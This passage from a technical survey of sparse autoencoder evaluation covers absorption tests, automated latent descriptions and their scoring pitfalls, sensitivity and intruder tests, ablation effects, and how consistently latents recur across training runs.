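C2R cut absorption by about two thirds without reducing the KL score. Matryoshka cut it by four fifths but left about 6% more KL divergence than BatchTopK, a small loss of accuracy that may be worth accepting for someone who needs reliable detectors. Jin and colleagues emphasise that C2R has the least absorption among designs that preserve reconstruction, but the difference between C2R and OrtSAE is within the uncertainty of these runs. All four designs had close to one main latent per letter, so this measure hardly distinguishes them.

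On Llama 3 8B, absorption was 0.147 for BatchTopK, 0.041 for C2R and 0.035 for Matryoshka. On Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.01 for every design, so there was little to improve.

Most of C2R's extra computation goes to searching for similar latents. Jin and colleagues limited this by computing the penalty only every fifth step and searching within random blocks of 8,192 latents. They report slightly more overhead than for OrtSAE, which adds less than 10% to training time. The share of dead latents rose from 0.06% to 0.90%. Doubling the penalty's weight lowered absorption further, from 0.059 to 0.043 in a single run, but increased the remaining KL divergence by 29%. They warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features that have similar directions.

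### Limits of the test

All versions of the test need a labelled concept, and most need a probe that can detect it. The language model must also represent the concept well. Karvonen and colleagues found different patterns on the much smaller Pythia-160M and attribute the difference to that model's weaker representations of concepts such as spelling.

Spelling is an unusual concept because a word's first letter has little to do with its meaning. Any latent for a particular word also identifies its first letter, so a letter has many more potential absorbers than most concepts. The test also uses prompts that ask for the first letter, whereas SAEs train on ordinary text. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the test to concept families in GPT-2, but most published absorption rates come from spelling tests.

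There is some evidence that SAEs often fail to reproduce human hierarchies based on meaning, as well as those based on spelling. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared latents for word lists such as weekdays and months with latents for broader groups such as "time". In 60% of cases, neither latent's set of tokens contained the other's, compared with 13% for random subsets of the broader group. This comparison does not measure absorption directly.

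A miss is an error only relative to the human label, and the latent may track something slightly different. For each SAE and letter, Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked for the most specific latent that fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. At least 70% of the tokens that latent fired on started with the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests a feature closer to "B near the start". Changing the label would turn some false alarms into hits, but the missed "st" tokens would still be misses because they fit both descriptions for S.

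Other misses may come from the language model. The latents for B and M often missed Indonesian verbs with the prefixes "ber-" and "meN-". The probe classified some of these verbs correctly, but other latents had absorbed only 1 of 84 of them for B and 6 of 243 for M. Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the misses to the model's weak representation of the first letter in these words. An evaluator can check for this by measuring the activation's component along the probe direction, both on missed tokens and on tokens where the latent fires. If the component is much smaller on the missed tokens, the latent may be correct not to fire.

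## Testing one latent on examples with and without its feature

The first-letter test is possible because anyone can check which words start with S. Most latents have no such labels, so an evaluator has to infer what a latent tracks from some examples and test that on others. Texts on which the latent fires are not enough, because they don't show what it misses. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents, 82 of 1,347 well-described latents fired on at most half of the new texts a language model wrote to resemble their own examples. Even a latent that fires on all the right texts may have no effect on the model's answers, and only an intervention can reveal that.

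### Choosing the examples

How an evaluator chooses examples determines which mistakes they can find. Texts on which a latent fires are enough to estimate its precision, but estimating its recall requires texts that contain the feature. Random text is a poor source of these. Suppose that in ten million tokens, a latent fires on 1,000 tokens with its feature and misses another 1,000. Its recall is 0.5, but a random sample of 100 tokens on which it does not fire would contain an average of 0.01 misses.

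| Examples | What they show | What they hide |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | The clearest cases of what the latent tracks | Other meanings at lower strengths, and all misses |
| Equal numbers from each tenth of the activations, ranked by strength | Whether the meaning changes with strength | All misses |
| Near misses | Whether the latent or its description is too broad or too narrow | How common such cases are in ordinary text |
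| Random text without activations | Whether a description is so vague that it fits almost anything | Nearly all misses, and any fine distinction |

The choice of examples also affects what the evaluator thinks the latent means. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had a language model describe latents from different selections of examples. Descriptions based on the strongest activations were short and specific but fitted weaker activations badly. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be informative. An evaluator who tested the first kind only on strong activations would have missed the poor fit to weaker ones.

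Near misses take more work to find. Delisle and Tan use texts on which the latent does not fire but another latent with a similar decoder direction does. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests reasoning latents on two sets of altered texts. One set keeps the reasoning but removes its surface cues, and the other keeps the cues but removes the reasoning. If such a cue were the word "therefore", a latent that tracked only that word would not fire on the first set and would wrongly fire on the second.

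Excerpt length also matters. In a 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of latents never fired on ten million tokens cut into 256-token texts, compared with only 5% when the texts were 1,024 tokens long. Some latents evidently need a long context, and short excerpts will make them look dead or unreliable.

### Describing a latent and predicting where it fires

In automated interpretation, one language model describes a latent from examples, and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires in new texts. Paulo and colleagues gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and it wrote a short description. They then tested the description on 100 texts that activate the latent and 100 that do not, taking ten of the activating texts from each tenth of the activations.

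The predictions can take several forms. In simulation, the oldest form, the second model predicts the latent's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In detection, the model predicts only whether the latent fires anywhere in a text. If it predicts that the latent fires in 85 of the 100 activating texts and 10 of the 100 others, its accuracy is $(85+90)/200 = 0.875$. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the model predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

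Using both fuzzing and detection can reveal why a description works. A description that names the right tokens but leaves out the context in which they activate the latent can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 descriptions. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

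A low score may come from a problem with the latent or with its description. A high score can also mislead, because descriptions tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the data, the description will probably be just "Tom", and it will get a perfect score. In an informal check, the researchers turned descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with the latents' activations. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

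Some published descriptions of latents are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines a latent that Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents, described as tracking web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description did not activate the latent, but texts about the programming language Dart did. Another latent supposedly tracked third-person singular verbs, but it fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. An evaluator can catch both kinds of error by writing a few texts that fit the description and running the SAE on them.

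The score also depends on which examples the evaluator draws. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly with new draws from the same data and calculated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents. For detection, this share was 18% in Pythia-160M and 7% in Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model. For simulation, it was about zero. The ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random selections would, even though average scores were mostly stable. Rewording the description mattered far less, with shares of 82% and 93% for detection.

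Part of this instability may come from the small dataset, because 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens contain few examples of a rare latent. The share would also be low if most latents were about equally interpretable, since there would be few stable differences to find. But anyone relying on the score of a single latent should still repeat the test with several draws and report the range.

Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored almost as well as trained ones, so even a stable, high score does not show that the SAE has learned anything about the model.

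### Precision on rare features

A test with equal numbers of examples with and without the feature makes a latent look far more precise than it is in ordinary text. If a feature occurs on a share $\pi$ of tokens, and the latent has recall $r$ and fires on a share $f$ of the tokens without the feature, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} .$$

Suppose the feature occurs on 1 in 10,000 tokens, with $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.001$.

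| | Tokens with the feature | Tokens without it | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% |
| Balanced test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1 | 99.9% |

To reach a precision of 90% on natural text, this latent would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. If the latent doesn't fire on any of 100 random tokens without the feature, the evaluator can conclude only that the rate is below about 3%, by the same reasoning as for latents that never fire. Confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such tokens with no false alarms.

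Drawing 100 of the latent's firings at random and counting how many have the feature takes much less work. In the example, about eight would. Checking only the strongest firings could overestimate precision, because they might all be correct while the false alarms are weak. If so, the evaluator can raise precision by ignoring activations below some threshold, though this loses some recall.

Descriptions have the same problem, because they have to predict something that rarely happens. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 scores by corrupting the labels of which inputs fit a description. They removed half of the positive labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or doubled their number, to imitate one that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases. F1, correlation and the area under the precision–recall curve did,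 but accuracy and AUC did not fall reliably. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one.)

Accuracy and AUC can be misleadingly high when a latent rarely fires. Suppose a latent fires on 1 in 10,000 tokens, and its description fits all of these tokens and an equal number of others. Only half of the tokens that fit the description activate the latent, which gives an F1 of 0.67. But the description's accuracy is 0.9999 and its AUC is 0.99995, because almost all tokens neither fit the description nor activate the latent.

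Correlation also failed when half of the examples strongly activated the latent and the rest were random, a common way to save money on simulation. With so few random examples, an overly broad description had little chance to produce false predictions.

### Finding the intruder

Evaluators can also test whether a latent's examples belong together without describing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted a method that researchers had used for groups of words. It has four steps:

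1. Draw four texts that activate the latent, all from the same tenth of its activations.
2. Add an intruder, a text that activates other latents but not this one.
3. Mark the activating tokens in the four texts, and about as many random tokens in the intruder.
4. Have a person or a language model pick the intruder, and repeat with new texts. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 20%.

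The researchers tried this on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open model, and served as the human judges. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, though they were usually somewhat lower.

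Scores for individual latents are imprecise because the human judges saw only 10 to 20 sets of texts for each. If a judge is right on 13 of 20 sets, the latent's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

In a variant of the test, all five texts activate the latent, but one comes from a different tenth of the activations. If a latent tracked a simple yes-or-no property, strong and weak examples would look alike and the judge could only guess. When one weak example was among four of the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. It did worse than chance, about 13%, at finding one strong example among weak ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents do not track a single yes-or-no property.

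A latent can score well even if it has more than one meaning. Suppose a latent fires equally often on two unrelated topics, and the judge always picks a text that resembles none of the others. If two of the four activating texts are on each topic, the intruder is the only text that resembles no other. If three are on one topic and one is on the other, the judge has to guess between the intruder and the single text on the second topic. If all four are on the same topic, the intruder is obvious. These splits have probabilities of 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8, so the expected score is $3/8 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 75\%$.

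Intruder detection also doesn't measure recall. Dictionary B's latent for feature a fires only on inputs that contain a, so its examples fit together perfectly, even though it misses a quarter of those inputs.

### Generating texts that should activate the latent

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such misses without labels by having a language model write new examples. They collected 15 excerpts that activate a latent, ten of them from its strongest activations, with up to ten tokens on either side of the activating token. They gave these excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini with the activating tokens marked, and asked it to write new texts that share what the excerpts have in common and vary in the same ways. The latent's sensitivity score is the share of ten new texts that activate it.

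The prompt does not describe the latent. When the researchers added a description, fewer of the new texts activated the latent, probably because the descriptions were too general. The new texts were not copies of the original excerpts, since they shared a run of five or more tokens with an original in 3.1% of comparisons, compared with 3.7% between two originals.

For the main test, the researchers sampled 10,000 latents from the million-latent SAE. They kept a latent if it had at least 15 activating excerpts in two million tokens and at least 90% of those excerpts still activated it after shortening. Most of the 2,061 remaining latents had high sensitivity.

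Of the 2,061 latents, 1,347 had an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9. Of those 1,347, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Across all the latents, sensitivity correlated only weakly with the interpretation score (0.24) and hardly at all with firing rate. Latents with high sensitivity but a poor interpretation score mostly looked meaningful on inspection, which suggests that the interpretation score was wrong.

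These results depend on GPT-4.1-mini having written suitable texts, so people rated 102 texts without knowing where each came from, comparing each one with examples for a latent.

| Text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the latent but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, one text "unrelated" |
| Real text that activates the latent | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
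| Written for a different latent | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The failed texts were therefore nearly as convincing as real ones. With only 24 real texts, the true rate behind the 83% could be as low as 64% or as high as 93%, so a moderate difference between the two groups is still possible. The raters could also judge only what people notice. A latent might depend on a detail of wording that none of them thought relevant, in which case not activating would be correct.

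Some failures come from the position of the trigger word. In about 30% of the new texts, at most five tokens came before it, and latents failed more often on these texts. Eight of the well-described latents had a sensitivity of zero, three of them possibly because their texts started with the trigger. An evaluator can check this by adding a neutral sentence before the text.

Ten texts are also too few to measure one latent's sensitivity precisely. If a latent fires on five of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly 24% to 76%. With many latents, some will score low by chance. If all 1,347 had a true sensitivity of 80%, about 44 would still fire on five or fewer of the ten texts, but probably none would fire on two or fewer. The 23 lowest scores are therefore much better evidence of low sensitivity than the other 59. If the low-scoring latents were tested again on 100 new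 texts, the range for one that fired on half of them would narrow to about 40% to 60%.

High scores are uncertain for different reasons. A latent that misses an arbitrary 5% of words starting with S has a 60% chance of firing on all ten texts. Language models also tend to write typical examples. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests on generated texts favour descriptions that are too narrow. If a latent fires on texts about pets, it will fire on every text about dogs, so "dogs" will look like a perfect description. Similarly, a latent could score well on the sensitivity test because GPT-4.1-mini never wrote the unusual cases it misses.

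### Sensitivity in wider dictionaries

Tian and colleagues ran the same test on 29 SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents, but between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity, much as first-letter latents have higher recall at a higher L0. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven designs they took from SAEBench, including Matryoshka SAEs, even though the absorption rates of Matryoshka SAEs hardly change with width.

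The filters complicate this comparison because they excluded 51% of latents in the SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. A latent that fails on its own shortened excerpts may need a longer context, which is a good reason to exclude it. But it may also fire unpredictably, and excluding such latents makes an SAE look better. If many of the excluded latents fire unpredictably, the real decline is steeper than the published one. The trend was similar when the researchers changed the 90% cutoff and when they weighted latents to give every SAE the same distribution of firing rates.

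Rare latents are missing at every width, so the 6% figure applies only to fairly common latents that work on short excerpts. These make up about a fifth of the dictionary, and nobody has measured the rest.

### Separating the senses of one word

Words with several meanings provide ready-made near misses. A latent for outer space should fire on "space" in a sentence about astronauts but not in one about the gap between someone's teeth. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half its meaning differs.

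The test compares which latent is most active on the word in each of the two sentences. The top latent should be the same if the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and different if the meanings differ. The score is F1, where a shared top latent counts as a hit when the meanings match and as a false alarm when they don't.

For "space", the top latent in the astronaut sentence promoted the output tokens "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while the top latent in the teeth sentence promoted "Layout" and "occupied".

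On GPT-2 small, ReLU SAEs had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. Researchers developed JumpReLU and TopK to improve reconstruction at the same sparsity, so Minegishi and colleagues conclude that a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity does not necessarily produce latents with clearer meanings. Similarly, from about the sixth layer on, top latents separated different meanings better even though the SAEs' reconstruction error and L0 both rose.

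The ranking of designs is weak evidence about the SAEs that people use now, because it comes from one small model and by default the researchers trained their SAEs on sentences from the same dataset as the test. An SAE can also get a fairly high F1 score without separating anything. If the same latent were always the most active, every pair would share it, giving a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, so a score means little unless it is higher than that.

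Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active latent may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. An SAE could have one strong latent for the token "space" and two weaker ones for its meanings. That SAE would fail the test on every pair with different meanings, even though its weaker latents separate the meanings correctly. An evaluator can instead test a particular latent by recording its activation on sentences with each meaning and calculating precision and recall.

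### Testing whether the model uses the latent

All the tests so far measure when a latent fires, but a model may contain the information that the latent tracks without using it for the output in question. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), for example, some latents tracked measurement quality, but neither removing nor imposing them changed the model's prediction of a particle's direction.

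To find out whether a latent matters, the evaluator has to change it and run the rest of the model. Ablation removes the latent's contribution, and steering adds some amount $s$ of its direction:

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - z_i d_i, \qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + s\,d_i .$$

The SAE's reconstruction error stays in the activation, as in the first-letter test. The evaluator then measures the change in an output $F$, such as the log-probability of the correct answer.

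In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) test latents on a single sentence. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The researchers had ranked latents by how closely their activations were related to the answers in this kind of task. Removing the top latent hardly changed the probability. Removing the 23rd changed the activation only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The researchers picked this sentence after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates a mismatch between rank and effect but does not show how common it is.

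An evaluator who wants to screen many latents can estimate the effects without removing each one. For a small change, the effect of ablation is approximately

$$\Delta F \approx -z_i\, d_i \cdot \nabla F(x),$$

added up over all tokens on which the latent fires. The gradient $\nabla F$ shows how sensitive the output is to each direction, and the evaluator needs to compute it only once per text. If a latent has a strength of 4 and the gradient along its direction is $-0.05$, removing it should raise the log-probability by about 0.2.

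Guo and colleagues tested the estimate on four models and found that it had the right sign for 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect. Predictions from a linear probe, which used only the statistical relation between latent and output, had the right sign for 17–35%. This was worse than chance partly because the probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that fire only on earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided most of this problem but still overestimated the effects.

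Gradient estimates become unreliable for large changes. When the researchers steered by a latent's highest observed activation, the estimate nearly always had the right sign. At five times that amount, the actual effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size. Strong steering is poor evidence anyway, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output, and such activations may never occur in normal use.

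A change in the output is also not enough to show that the latent does what its description suggests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* divides the drop in the intended output by the average change in all other outputs. If removing a latent lowers the intended output by 0.8 and shifts the others by an average of 0.02, this ratio is 40. A ratio close to 1 means the removal did general damage. Setting latents that partly share the largest principal component to zero can cause such damage, because their contributions no longer cancel. A useful control is to remove other active latents whose contributions have about the same length.

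The evaluator should repeat the intervention on several texts and look at each effect before averaging. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) measures a latent's effect separately in different contexts, since it may promote different tokens in each. The average effect could then be close to zero even if the latent matters in every context. The model may also use a feature even when removing its latent has little effect on a text, because another latent may carry the same information. The evaluator should therefore also remove such latents together.

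Some latents are easier to understand from their effects than from the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. A description based on its activating texts scored only 0.6 on detection, because those texts share little except that a word about reputation is likely to come next. In their tests, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly clearer effects on the output. Discarding every latent with a poor description would therefore exclude latents like this one.

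## Checking that a feature recurs across training runs, data and dictionary sizes

A latent can pass every test on one SAE and be missing from the next SAE trained on the same activations. This can happen because training starts from random weights and the loss has many solutions of about equal quality. To check whether a latent depends on the starting weights, an evaluator retrains the SAE with another random seed and looks for a counterpart. In well-trained SAEs, from about 30% to over 80% of latents have one, depending on the SAE and on what counts as a counterpart. A latent that recurs is not an accident of one run, but it could still be an error that recurs in every run.

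### Matching decoder directions

Two SAEs may learn the same directions in a different order, so the evaluator has to pair their latents before comparing them. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity. One-to-one assignment allows each latent only one partner and maximises the total similarity. Suppose latents A and B in one SAE have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with latent X in the other, and 0.2 and 0.3 with latent Y. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A and B with X, a good counterpart for each, while one-to-one assignment pairs A with X and B with Y, leaving B with a similarity of 0.3.

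The choice of matching method usually matters little for SAEs of equal width. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two methods selected nearly identical sets of matching latents. One-to-one assignment is slower, taking a few hours for two dictionaries of 65,536 latents in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026).

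Most researchers count two latents as a match if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This standard is loose, because about half of each direction's squared length can be perpendicular to the other direction. Two latents that both match a third may also be perpendicular to each other. An evaluator should therefore report the share of latents that have a match at each of several thresholds.

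The result also needs a comparison with random dictionaries. In $n$ dimensions, the closest of $m$ random directions to a given feature has a cosine slightly below $\sqrt{2\ln m / n}$, which is 0.16 for 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions. Chance produces almost no matches above 0.7 in a model of that size, but it can account for much of an average cosine, especially in small networks. Uniformly random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because two SAEs trained on the same activations will both tend to learn features along the directions in which those activations vary most.

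### Matching firings

Two latents with similar directions may fire on different inputs. To check, the evaluator runs both SAEs on the same tokens and computes the latents' Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. Dictionaries A and B from the ten-input example show how the measures can give different results.

| Latent in A | Latent in B | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine | Jaccard overlap |
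|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| b | combined | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) counts a latent as shared only if it has the same partner in the encoder and decoder assignments and both cosines are at least 0.7. Even by this strict definition, A and B share all their latents, although B's latent for *a* misses two of the eight inputs that contain *a*. With a threshold of 0.75, they would share none.

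Jaccard overlap needs its own baseline because rare latents overlap less by chance. Two latents that fire independently on 20% of tokens have an overlap of 0.11, while two that fire on 0.1% have an overlap of 0.0005. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore compares each latent with random sets of tokens of the same size. An evaluator can also correlate the two latents' activations to account for how strongly each latent fires.

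Matching latents by direction and matching them by firings can lead to the same conclusion. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched latents for the vision model CLIP both ways and got the same ranking of methods. Comparing directions needs no data, so an evaluator can start with that and then check firings for the latents that matter.

### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Both used the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only the initial weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

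Many of the latents without a counterpart had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

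Song and colleagues measure consistency with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between two learned dictionaries, rather than between a learned dictionary and the true one. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents scored about 0.80. This score is an average cosine over matched pairs of latents, so it can't be compared directly with the share of latents that recur. For example, the average would be 0.80 if three quarters of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.35.

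But the different measure only partly explains the higher figure. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, Song and colleagues report that 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Their dictionaries were half as wide as those of Paulo and Belrose, who found that narrower dictionaries share more latents. Song and colleagues also trained on the residual stream and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

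Their results support using the cosine as a sign of shared meaning. A language model rated the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 8.3 for cosines above 0.58 and 4.1 for cosines between 0.34 and 0.58. Latents that fired more often also recurred more reliably. The average cosine was 0.51 for latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times.

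Researchers disagree about whether TopK or ReLU SAEs are more consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were, while two other groups, Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues, found the opposite. Rare latents may explain part of the disagreement, since Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many latents that hardly ever fired, and these lowered the average consistency. A latent that never fires keeps a roughly random direction, so an evaluator should state whether the consistency figure includes dead latents.

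### Reconstruction settles first

An SAE's reconstruction error can stabilize long before its latents are reproducible. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that with limited training on stored activations, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between two dictionaries is within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. Longer training makes the directions more similar, but agreement on when latents fire and what effects they have lags behind.

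Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* tracks reconstruction loss and agreement between runs for dictionaries trained on 128-dimensional activations from a small arithmetic transformer. The loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data. The average best cosine between latents from different runs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and reached 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries. Resampling dead latents briefly raised this average to 0.888 at the tenth pass, but it then fell below the level reached without resampling. Liu calls the spike "phantom consistency". It may occur because resampling points latents in both runs towards the same badly reconstructed inputs.

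More passes over the same activations do not replace new data. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts latents from different seeds as matching only if their cosine similarity is above 0.9. By this measure, 19.8% of latents matched after training on about 200 million activations, compared with less than 0.4% after many passes over only 12,288 activations.

The same paper shows why the runs need different initial weights. Two SAEs that started from the same weights but saw the data in a different order shared 30% of their latents, and this share had fallen during training. Shared starting weights therefore leave similarities that training only gradually removes. This matters for published collections too. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

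Shared starting weights may also affect the results in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), which compares SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 28.9% at 50 million, though reconstruction was already close to the reference. Even at 5 million tokens, 67% of latents had the same partner in the encoder and decoder assignments. But in two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes, both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights. One of these two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2, and its descriptions share little beyond mentioning mathematical expressions. The encoder and decoder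 assignments may therefore agree because the SAEs started from the same weights, even when the matched latents don't represent the same feature.

### Latents that vary within a recurring space

With only two runs, an evaluator cannot distinguish a latent that always recurs from one that recurs half the time. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and estimated for each latent

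$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for latent } i}{95} .$$

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Few evaluators can do 96 runs, but a handful of runs gives only weak guarantees. If a latent recurs in all of three other runs, its true probability of recurring could still be as low as 37%. To show that the probability is at least 95%, the latent would have to recur in all of 59 runs.

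Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to compare their effects. Removing the unstable latents still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones did. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones.

The unstable latents nevertheless seem to come from a region of activation space that recurs. For example, any two non-parallel directions in a plane span it, so one SAE may learn one pair and the next SAE another. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 recurred in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. Delisle and Tan found latents that share the largest principal component,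 and these vary between runs in a similar way.

In GPT-2, the space spanned by one run's unstable latents accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs. Much of this fit would be expected by chance, because these spaces have an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, and a random subspace of that size would capture 60% of a direction's squared length on average. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run gives stronger evidence. It did about equally well on other runs, with an F1 of around 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for calling every latent unstable.

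About 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens of training. Sparsity made a larger difference. Raising $k$ from 32 to 80 lowered the share of stable latents from 62% to 50% and raised the share of unstable ones from 5% to 12%. In an L1-trained ReLU SAE with about 62 active latents, 81% of latents were stable, but the SAE explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with 64 active latents.

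### The case for stable features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that these differences are compatible with a fixed set of true features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a dictionary of $M$ "atomic" features, and that each such sum determines which features are present. If enough combinations of features occur, this dictionary is unique. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions on one input.

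Their recovery principle extends this to SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the $i$-th most common feature. An SAE with $m$ latents, the correct sparsity and a nearly optimal loss recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j ,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum is the total frequency of the features for which the SAE has no room. As $m$ grows, the sum shrinks and the SAE recovers more features, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak, however. If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, it covers fewer than 64 features for an SAE with 4,096 latents, though simulated SAEs recovered many more.

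The principle predicts that larger SAEs keep many features of smaller ones, that SAEs trained on different data share the features common in both datasets, and that large enough SAEs contain both general and specific features. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on about 90 million texts. They used two models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which each turn a text into a single vector, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

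In SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match above 0.7 in every larger SAE. Matching by activations gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on different data shared 26 to 59% of their directions. Principal components fitted to the same datasets shared at most 15%, so similarity between the datasets alone does not explain the matches.

For the third prediction, the researchers tracked the best latent for "starts with a". The table shows its recall on three groups of inputs.

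| Latents in SAE | Starts with "ab" | Starts with "ap" | Starts with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

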